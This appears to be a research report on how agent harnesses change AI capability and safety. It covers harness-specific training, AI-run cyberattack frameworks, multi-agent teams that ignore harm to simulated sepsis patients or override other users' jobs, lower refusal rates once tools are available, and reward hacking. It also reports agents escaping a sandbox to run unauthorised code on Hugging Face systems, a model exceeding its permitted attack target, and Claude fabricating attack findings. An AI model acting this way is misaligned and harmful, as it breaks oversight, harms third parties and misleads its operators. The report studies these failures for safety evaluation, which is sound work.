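A developer can train a model to suit a harness instead of adapting the harness to the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the results, and training adjusts the model's weights so that the choices in successful attempts become more likely. If the attempts take place inside Codex, the model learns to work with Codex's tools, prompts and way of handling the history.

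Training a model inside a finished product's harness used to require rewriting the harness to work with the training software. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by placing a relay between the harness and the model. The harness sends requests to the relay as if it were the usual model provider. The relay passes them to the model being trained, records every token and returns the reply in the format the harness expects. The method works even if the harness is a closed program, because training requires only the traffic between the harness and the model.

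Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, separately in four harnesses. In each harness, the model attempted 293 programming tasks 16 times each. They then tested each trained version on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 points |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 points |
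| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 points |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 points |

The model already had the programming ability to solve about a third of the problems, as its scores in Pi and Qwen Code show. Its 3.8% score in Codex probably reflects unfamiliar tools and an unfamiliar way of submitting answers, and most of the 22.6-point gain probably came from learning to use them. In Qwen Code, which Alibaba built for its own models, it had little of this left to learn. The 0.6-point gain there is three problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

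The choice of harness made a difference of up to 30.8 points before training and up to 14.0 afterwards. So a gap that looks like a property of the harness can shrink when only the weights change. The student models described earlier similarly absorbed part of what their harnesses did. Xu and colleagues do not report how the Codex-trained model performs in the other harnesses, so it is unclear how much general skill it gained.

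*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a single model both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness, so the model and harness change together. Testers then have no fixed model whose hidden ability they could measure by trying different harnesses.

Training can also lead to reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. Xu and colleagues saw significant reward hacking when they gave every model call in an attempt credit for the final result. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) includes safeguards against this, and reports that training on about 6,000 examples raised the score of the larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

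Strictly, none of these gains count as overhang for fixed weights, because the weights changed. That is little reassurance for an open model, since anyone with the weights can train it further. A tester who tried Qwen3.5-4B only in Codex would have seen a score of 3.8%, but anyone with the weights could have reached 26.4% after a short training run.

### How much overhang remains?

The 2025 forum post *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* argues that companies move on to the next model before they have learned what the current one can do. Researchers put far more work into improving the newest models than into studying old ones such as GPT-3, which could leave many abilities undiscovered. If so, a model that barely reaches a danger limit in tests may already be well past it. The post predicts that people will underestimate this risk because they tend to treat what they don't know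 as if it didn't exist.

Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that METR had worked hard on harnesses for its own tasks and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to train their models better. METR's 2024 tests of GPT-4 support this, since OpenAI's training had added 25 points, while METR's harness work added only 8. A commenter also noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with just a command line and 74% in a fuller harness.

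In the Darwin Gödel Machine's results, the harness mattered much more than the model, but only because the starting harness was so poor. In that bare harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.0% and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0%. In the final harness, the older model scored 50.0% and the newer one 59.5%. The trials of popular coding agents, which start from good harnesses, mostly found small differences.

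Another commenter thought that overhang had stayed stable or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out most of the abilities that are easy to reach. The commenter thought that vast amounts of computation might match the results of a model 6 to 12 months newer, but at an impractical cost. AISI's later cyber tests suggest that this was too cautious, at least in that field. With a larger token budget, the time horizon was seven times as long, which equals about 13 months of progress at AISI's estimated pace, and each attempt cost about $10. The blogger joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that it is already clear to experts that many scores would rise if models could put adequate labour into each task.

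The sceptics also asked for a concrete task that current models failed but could complete with a better harness. The author had no example, and replied that people would know in three years, just as they had learned much more about using models over the previous three. This is a reasonable argument that some overhang exists, but it doesn't show how large the overhang is.

One commenter proposed a better test, checking whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the best possible elicitation. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol in VISTA came close to the later GPT-6 Astra, but Sol was only a few months older, and the two scores come from different sets of games. Nobody has run the test properly across many kinds of work, partly because people have little reason to spend months on a model that a cheaper and better one has replaced.

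How much a better harness can still improve a released model probably depends on how much effort has already gone into that kind of task. Companies compete fiercely over coding agents, so most of the easy improvements have already been made. Far fewer people have built harnesses for running a small business. When Anthropic had Claude run a shop, its staff thought many of the mistakes happened because Claude lacked careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools. A sceptic replied that models are also worse at such work than at coding, so the higher number of errors doesn't prove that better software would prevent them.

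For tasks like these, one commenter suggested assuming that a model could do as well as it does on tasks its developers train it for heavily. This gives a cautious estimate of the model's hidden ability, but another commenter objected that the estimate cannot cover abilities nobody has thought to look for, and that current elicitation methods may work less well on more advanced models.

Research could narrow the disagreement, but the post's author points out that measuring the overhang also helps developers build more capable systems, because a technique that draws more out of an old model will often work on a new one too. Leaving the overhang unmeasured is especially risky with open-weight models. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers if someone finds a dangerous use for it, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

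## Attack frameworks built around existing models

Anyone with access to a model can build a harness for it, including people the developer would never knowingly supply. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group of spies had built one around Claude Code, and a year later several governments were warning about similar attack software, much of it free to download. These incidents are strong evidence that outsiders can use a released model to do serious harm, but much weaker evidence of how much the harnesses added to the models' abilities.

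### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations across several countries. These included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

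The attackers built an orchestration framework around Claude Code. It divided each operation among several instances of Claude, kept records so that work could resume days later, and combined the results. Most of the tools it used were ordinary open-source security programs, and the attackers mainly wrote code to connect them to the model. They had no access to Claude's weights, which stayed on Anthropic's servers.

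Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

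It is unclear what the 80–90% measures. In those two examples, people contributed about 4–5% of the working time, using the midpoint of each range. Their share of operations would be even smaller, because the system made several requests a second at its peak. The 10–20% that Anthropic attributes to people is therefore probably a judgement about effort that gives their decisions more weight than the time they took. The 80–90% figure also doesn't measure how well the work went, so a framework that did 85% of the work and failed against every target would still score 85%.

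During the campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The framework had no reliable way to check these claims, so the attackers had to check them all themselves. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Coding agents fail in the same way when they report that they have verified work that is wrong.

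### Doubts about the account

Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned the account when it appeared, partly because they could not check it. The document names no victims, includes no technical traces that other investigators could look for on their own networks, and does not set out the evidence linking the group to China.

Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. If the attackers did some of the work by hand or with other software, the company would not know, and Claude's share of the whole operation would be lower than 80–90%.

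Anthropic has a commercial reason to portray its model as powerful, and it ends the report by urging security teams to use AI for defence. But it also admits that its own product took part in espionage and that the model fabricated results, both of which reflect badly on the product. Later reports from other organisations make the central claim more plausible, that a model can carry out most steps of a real intrusion, but they don't confirm the details of this campaign.

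### From one campaign to many

The human role in AI-assisted attacks shrank during 2026. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign, reported by Google's threat researchers, in which attackers used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass credential theft in under six hours. But *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets when it published its September review of AI threats.

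Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system used several models, including leading commercial ones and others that the attackers could run themselves. Its targets appear to have been mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google identified the operators as Russian speakers from comments in the code but did not name a group or a state. Investigators found the system on an exposed server that also held data from victims, so at least some of the attacks had succeeded.

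This doesn't necessarily mean that models had stopped making things up. An unattended system can be wrong often and still be useful if each failure is only a minor setback. After programmers fixed two serious flaws in the web language PHP in October, hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited them appeared within days. Google's analysts thought most were probably AI-generated, and most did not work.

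The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls such software "agentic offensive frameworks". Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, lists five, including ARTEX, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI. By November the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

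Other governments issued similar warnings within days of each other. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that Switzerland had confirmed its first intrusions assisted by an AI agent. Italy's cybersecurity agency described a team of six agents that worked without human help and compromised large numbers of systems within hours in the attacks the agency observed. Canadian officials described cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target.

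No published count separates these attacks from ordinary ones. Greig notes that incident response firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. The frameworks may account for some of that rise, but better models, more attackers and more vigilant victims would also increase the number.

### New abilities or more attacks?

CISA says the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try a wider variety of routes, but do not change the attackers' tactics or the weaknesses they exploit.

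Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes it as finding that the frameworks offer "no new capability" to the typical attacker and also that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both can be true, because a professional could already perform each step but could not search every system as thoroughly across so many targets at so little cost.

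Beginners may gain more from these frameworks. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. But an executive at the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals are still working out how to use the frameworks. On Russian-language forums, some were asking for tutors or offering to work for free to learn. The executive expected a bigger change if someone sells the frameworks as a ready-to-use service.

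An attack framework can produce many more successful attacks through scale alone, even if it is worse than a person at each one. Suppose a team has 200 working hours a week, spends 20 hours on each target and succeeds against 10% of them. It attacks ten targets a week and gets into one. With a framework that needs only 20 minutes of human time per target, the same team can attack 600. If the success rate falls to 2%, it still gets into 12. An investigator who counted intrusions would see a twelvefold rise, although the chance of success against any one target had fallen by four-fifths.

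Speed can also matter when there is a deadline. If an organisation repairs a flaw two days after learning of it, attackers who need three days will always fail, but attackers who need only three hours may get in using the same tactics. CISA's distinction between speed and tactics is useful to defenders because it means that familiar precautions still work, but the extra harm from faster attacks could still be large.

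The frameworks exploit only familiar weaknesses, with one possible exception. Greig cites an Amazon report alleging that Chinese hackers used Cairn to discover a flaw unknown to the software's makers while breaching universities in Asia. A framework that regularly found such flaws would give most attackers something they previously lacked, but one alleged case doesn't show that this happens regularly.

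### What the incidents prove about overhang

None of the incidents includes a comparison of the attack framework with an ordinary harness running the same model, so none can demonstrate overhang by itself.

Anthropic's closest comparison is between the espionage campaign and attacks it had identified in June 2025, in which people directed the work throughout. But different attackers ran those earlier operations, and they may have used different versions of Claude. The comparison shows that the espionage group delegated more to the model, but not whether the earlier attackers could have delegated as much with the software they had.

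The "handful" of successes among 30 targets is at best a rough measure of how well the new harness worked. Nobody knows how often Claude would have got into the same organisations in plain Claude Code, so the headroom is unknown. It may have been small, because Claude Code was already a capable product.

Anthropic concludes from the attackers' reliance on ordinary tools that cyber capability increasingly comes from combining widely available parts. The campaign fits that conclusion, but it fits equally well with the model having supplied nearly all the ability and the framework having mostly saved the operators' time. Anthropic's staff had expected such abilities to develop, and say they were struck by how quickly it happened at scale. That is some evidence that the campaign revealed a new use more than a hidden ability.

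Laboratory tests support the same conclusion about the later attacks. AISI saw a model complete an entire simulated intrusion in April 2026, months before the NCSC noticed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The comparison is loose because many of the attackers used cheaper models than the one AISI tested, and a framework could still be what makes a cheap model effective.

Incident reports are also a poor sample of attack frameworks. Investigators learn only about attacks that someone detected, and these frameworks leave conspicuous traces. A framework that added far more ability but left fewer traces might be missing from the record. Hundreds of conspicuous but failed attacks might also be missing because no victim reported them.

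### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could answer the question on a simulated network, with permission and no connection to real systems. They would need to hold the model, token budget and time limit fixed while changing the harness, and the ordinary harness would have to be a good one. They would also have to treat refusals the same way in both conditions, or they would partly be measuring differences in how often the model refused.

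Three comparisons would separate the explanations that the incidents leave mixed together.

| What stays the same | What changes | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model, budget and network | Attack framework or ordinary coding harness | Ability that the framework adds |
| Framework, budget and network | Older or newer model | Ability that the newer model adds |
| Model, network and the operators' level of skill | Beginners with or without the framework | How far the framework replaces expertise |

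For each attempt, the researchers would record how far it got, how long it took, what it cost and how many minutes of human help it needed. If the framework finished in a quarter of the time but completed no more attacks, CISA's description would be right. If it completed attacks that the ordinary harness never completed, even when given plenty of time and tokens, that would be direct evidence of overhang.

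Comparing a framework with an ordinary harness would not take a very large number of attempts. If 30% of attempts succeeded with the ordinary harness and 60% with the framework, about 42 attempts with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI reports that a long attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 84 attempts would cost about $7,100. Results from one network might not hold on others, so a convincing study would need several networks, including some that the framework's programmers had never seen.

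AI companies already have records of what attackers do with a model, so a company could compare attackers' success rates with and without these frameworks on the same version of the model. But the result would be hard to interpret, because attackers who can build a good framework are probably also better at other parts of an attack.

### Who can stop what

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over a ten-day investigation, notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and improved its detection systems. Google (2026) announced in February that it had disabled accounts linked to malicious activity and strengthened its Gemini models against misuse. It took similar steps in September against several newer campaigns, according to SecurityBrief.

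Unlike closing accounts, strengthening the hosted model's safeguards also affects harnesses that the company has never seen, because every harness that relies on the model has to call it. But stronger safeguards can hinder defenders, who use many of the same tools for authorised tests of their own systems. The NCSC notes that these frameworks were originally designed for such tests. Anthropic's own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence from the espionage campaign.

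No provider can see the whole attack. The system Google found could use several models, so its operators might lose access to one and continue with another. The NCSC also mentions illegal resellers of access to commercial models, who stand between the provider and the real user. SecurityBrief describes one intrusion in which the attacker ran AI models through the victim's cloud account. A campaign that lasts less than six hours may also end before anyone reviews the account behind it.

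The owner of a public framework has even less control once people have copied it. ThreatBook, a China-based security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. It discontinued the framework's open-source version on 26 November, after attackers had used CyberStrikeAI. ThreatBook removed the project from the code-sharing site GitHub and now offers a closed edition only to verified businesses. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that users had already made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub and that independent copies were still available after the removal.

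Many of those 1,300 copies are probably idle, as people often copy a project and never run it. The withdrawal may also have helped by ending official updates and giving newcomers a reason to distrust the copies, which ThreatBook warned might be unsafe. Still, a determined attacker needs only one working copy, and abuse had occurred despite the project's notice that people should test only systems they owned or had permission to test.

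Downloaded weights are even harder to control because nobody can recall them. When an attacker runs an open model on private computers, no provider can monitor the requests or cut off access. Users can also improve an old framework without further work on its code by replacing its model with a better open one. CyberStrikeAI's remaining copies may therefore become more dangerous as open models improve.

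Much of the defensive work falls to the organisations under attack. CISA advises them to install security updates promptly, expose fewer systems to the internet, require stronger logins and watch for sudden bursts of activity. The NCSC thinks good basic security can prevent nearly everything it has seen so far. For now, the frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, but the NCSC warns that this could change if future versions are designed to be stealthier.

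## Agent teams: whether safety results for one agent carry over

People build attack frameworks to cause harm, but a harness can also make a model behave less safely unintentionally. Developers mostly test safety by giving one model a request and checking its response. If the model behaves differently in a team or with tools, a good result on such a test may not apply to the product.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that groups of agents with a common goal could accomplish more than a single agent while acting less in line with their safety training. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* and tried to fix it.

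### One agent or nine

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams, using five Claude models. In one job, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers scored the finished program on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

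The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a share x of the patients brings the average cost to 500 + 3,500x dollars, so the budget covers treatment for at most 14 of the 100 patients. Even if all 14 had sepsis, the program would catch only half the cases. The agents therefore had to decide how far to favour patients over the budget.

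The team had a manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders shared a folder but could not message each other. In a second job, the agents built a program that recommends 50 news articles from a set of 90. The program was supposed to attract many views and avoid misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

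The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points worse the teams did than a single agent.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59.5 | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −35.7 | −16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −34.8 | −12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.9 | −13.8 |
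| Claude Opus 4.1 | −4.7 | −14.6 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A small gap on one task therefore does not guarantee a small gap on another, and more capable models do not reliably have smaller gaps.

The sepsis gap probably reflects poor checking as well as a preference for saving money. With the best remedy, Mythos Preview's team caught 84.2 percentage points more of the cases than the ordinary team, so the ordinary team caught less than 16% on average. The budget left room to treat 14 patients, and choosing them at random would have caught about 14% of cases. By the same arithmetic, Mythos Preview working alone caught about 75% at most, which is also well short of the 95% goal.

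### Diffusion of responsibility

People in a group may fail to act because each leaves it to someone else, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility." To look for this in the teams, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each run and check whether any agent had tried the complete program on real data, noticed that it was failing patients, and attempted to fix it.

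Mythos Preview's teams did all of these less often than the single agent, and other models showed similar patterns. Some agents saw the harm but said that another agent should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it. Staying within an assigned module can be sensible, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work may cause new problems. But if every coder stays within its module, there may be nobody checking whether the whole program is safe.

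Across the five models, a single agent's detection rate for sepsis was 24.1 points higher than a team's. In a regression that also accounted for testing, noticing and repairing, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so these behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap. They may not have caused it, because the researchers did not control which runs included them. The annotating model also had access to each run's final score, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

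On the news job, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. Agents on that job rarely noticed the harm. Diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis results well, but something else must account for most of the difference on news.

### Which remedies worked

The most successful remedy combined two changes. The manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any file. The manager also wrote safety requirements for the whole program and gave them to every coder before work began. The table shows, in percentage points, how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team did.

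| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |

The two changes seem to work in different ways. With a safety lead, teams tested the complete program more often and fixed more of the problems they found. The document did not increase testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own modules. Some of that effect comes from mentioning safety at all. For comparison, the researchers also ran a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. Teams with both changes fell between that agent and a single agent without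 the extra sentences.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager all failed to close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety also failed, as did asking coders to report concerns to the manager. The group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal and Opus 4.7 somewhat, but not Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6.

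On the news job, the combined remedy brought every model's team except Opus 4.6's to within a few points of a single agent running the same model. The lead alone added only 1.5 points on average, which fits the weaker evidence for diffusion of responsibility on this job.

The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with unethical requests such as getting around sanctions. Sonnet 4.6 graded each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7. Teams running Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. With prompts that stressed business goals, Opus 4.7 scored 0.81 points lower in a team without managers and 0.95 lower in one with them. Other models had smaller gaps. However, the analysis excludes attempts that produced no proposal, which made up 124 of 150 attempts in one condition.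 If some of those agents were refusing an unethical job, the scores omit their safest behaviour.

All five models come from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. The tasks come from Shen and colleagues, who had already found a gap on them, so teams doing ordinary work may show a smaller gap.

### One agent for everyone or one each

The coders in those teams shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different person. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings:

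- Researchers share an overnight budget of AI tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers share the machines that test code before a release deadline.
- Urgent patients compete for appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Groups of people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip booking.

In each scenario, the researchers compared one coordinator acting for all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The table gives results for teams whose agents could send messages. For the token budget and the release, it shows the value achieved as a share of the maximum possible. For the clinic, it shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

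| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group bookings, one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

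Agents needed messaging in some settings and did worse with it in others. Without it, Opus 5's score in the token budget setting fell to 7%. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 scored 11.5 points higher without messaging.

The coordinator had an advantage because it received every request in one conversation. But missing information doesn't explain all of the teams' failures. When a patient's details arrived over several calls and Opus 5's team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run in 80% of cases. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted also fell from 66% to 10% as the number of researchers sharing tokens rose from 4 to 16.

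A group of agents can get a better result while behaving worse. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher. Most of the measures are about coordination, so the gaps in the table don't directly show how often agents behave unethically.

The remedies that worked depended on the setting. For the token budget, teams of four or eight did better than the coordinator once they had a leader told to rank jobs by value. For group bookings, giving one agent sole control of the checkout made almost no difference. The usual problem was timing. The request had nearly always been sent, but the agent placing the order often did not yet have it in its context. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed attempts unchanged, the request was honoured 45.5% of the time. Blocking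 the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%.

At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients the same day and acting on information from relatives raised Opus 5's team to 95.3% and Sonnet 5's to 91.8%, both better than the ordinary coordinators. A badly coordinated team may therefore need only a small change to its harness, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents from different users may meet where nobody can appoint a leader or write the rules.

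### The same request with and without tools

Moving from one agent to a team changes many things at once. Other researchers made a simpler comparison by giving one model the same harmful request both in chat and with tools.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models in several steps. In ordinary chat, Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of harmful requests. With an agent prompt but no tools, it refused 96.3%. With relevant tools visible but instructions to reply in words, it refused 39.5%, and with instructions to use the tools, it refused 9.6%.

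Refusals fell for every model, by 15.5 points for Gemma 4 12B and 84.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The agent-style prompt alone had little effect, so most of the change came from showing the model the tools and telling it to use them. The exact sizes of the drops are less certain than their direction, because a second model judged the chat replies while a program checked for harmful tool calls in the other cases.

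Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, counted only requests that a model had refused in chat. With tools available, five open models made an unsafe tool call on 10% to 52% of the matching requests. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it rarely used tools, and every tool call it made in response to a harmful request was unsafe.

A safety reminder in the prompt reduced the problem much more for some models than for others. Compared with a neutral prompt, it cut its rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. The tool versions of the requests named particular tools, so their wording differed slightly from that of the chat versions.

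In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests that included an image, with and without a loop in which the model could zoom in, read text or run code. Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with the loop, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The rate rose less for leading commercial models, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

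One possible reason is that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results pile up. Failures did increase with the number of tool calls, but this is weak evidence, because a model that decides to refuse has no reason to keep calling tools. In a better test, repeating the request and image just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average. The information from the tools mattered little, since failures were about as common when a fake zoom tool returned the original image unchanged (34.2%) as when the tool worked (34.0%).

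### Harnesses that changed little or helped

Giving tools to a model that had none is a bigger change than moving it from one working harness to another. In *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), 12 models attempted 100 everyday tasks in five harnesses. The grading included safety rules, such as not revealing a private calendar entry, and on most tasks an attempt passed only if it met every correctness and safety criterion. Average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses, and Koc and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness had little effect on safety.

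A harness can also leave answers to safety questions nearly unchanged. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal. The models answered safely 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% in a ReAct loop and 75.0% when a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer. These differences were within the two percentage points that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter.

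The critic helped on some tests, raising the share of truthful answers from 83.5% to 87.6%. In a third harness, which split each question among several workers, the overall safety score fell to 68.6%. Some of this drop may be a measurement problem, because the workers usually did not see the multiple-choice options, and changing a question's format can move a safety score by 5 to 20 points even without a harness. The overall score also averages opposite effects on different models. On the flattery test, this harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

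These questions only required models to give answers. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests the actions of coding agents. It has 212 tasks that contain a trap, such as a software package that steals passwords, and pairs each with a harmless version. The harmless versions help distinguish safe behavior from inability, since an agent that can't install the package will also avoid the theft. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the harmless versions and caused harm on 20.9% of the risky ones. Across 11 models and five harnesses, the choice of harness affected safety more for the stronger models, while the weaker ones were vulnerable in all five harnesses.

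*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) reports that changing the harness to one that improves task completion can make an agent either more or less safe. Moving from the open-source harness OpenClaw to Claude Code improved both completion and safety. Moving from OpenClaw to Codex improved completion but reduced safety, because GPT-5.4 took many more actions in Codex.

A harness can also include a check designed to prevent harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 22.0% on a set of computer tasks chosen to provoke unsafe behaviour. The rate fell to 4.3% with Auto-review, a safeguard in Codex that can block the agent's actions. GPT-6 Astra had a much lower failure rate without the safeguard, so its rate fell only from 2.4% to 1.8%.

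### OpenAI's authorised-target test

In July 2026, several agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and ran unauthorised code on systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were only supposed to be solving a security exercise, but the incident caused real harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes one agent that cited what its peers were doing as a reason to continue.

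OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

This comparison is between two models and doesn't measure the effect of a harness. Astra may keep to its target as a single agent but behave differently in a team, where it can receive only part of the instructions or see other agents break the rule. A long task could have a similar effect if compaction drops the sentence that names the permitted target. Nobody has shown that either happens with Astra, but the sepsis results are a reason to check.

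Like the proposed experiment on attack frameworks, a comparison of harnesses would hold the model and budget fixed. It would also keep the permissions and safeguards the same. Testers would change one feature at a time, such as the number of agents, the messages between them or the way the harness shortens the history. They would need to confirm that every agent had received the rule and record whether it got far enough to break it, because an agent that gets stuck early can appear to follow the rule. A harmless version of each task, like those that Feng and colleagues built, would help testers check whether agents can get that far.

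Sol would be a useful model for such a test because its 48% rate of breaking the rule could rise or fall. Astra's rate is 0%, so the test could only show an increase, and a small one would be easy to miss. If a team of Astra agents broke the rule in 5% of attempts, testers would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

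## Safety frameworks and laws: allowing for capability added later

A developer can test a model only in harnesses that exist before its release. To allow for better ones, the developer needs an estimate of how much capability they might add and a rule for acting on that estimate. Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt at such an estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), reviewing many kinds of post-training enhancement, from web browsing to agent harnesses. They also suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers put protective measures in place while a model is still some way below the level judged dangerous.

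### Training compute as a unit

A ten-point rise can be a large improvement on one benchmark and a small one on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted such gains into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

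1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers instead of running their own experiments. In step 3, they usually looked for a larger model that the enhanced one had beaten. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. Toolformer also had a translation tool but did not improve significantly at translation, so the gain there was about 1.

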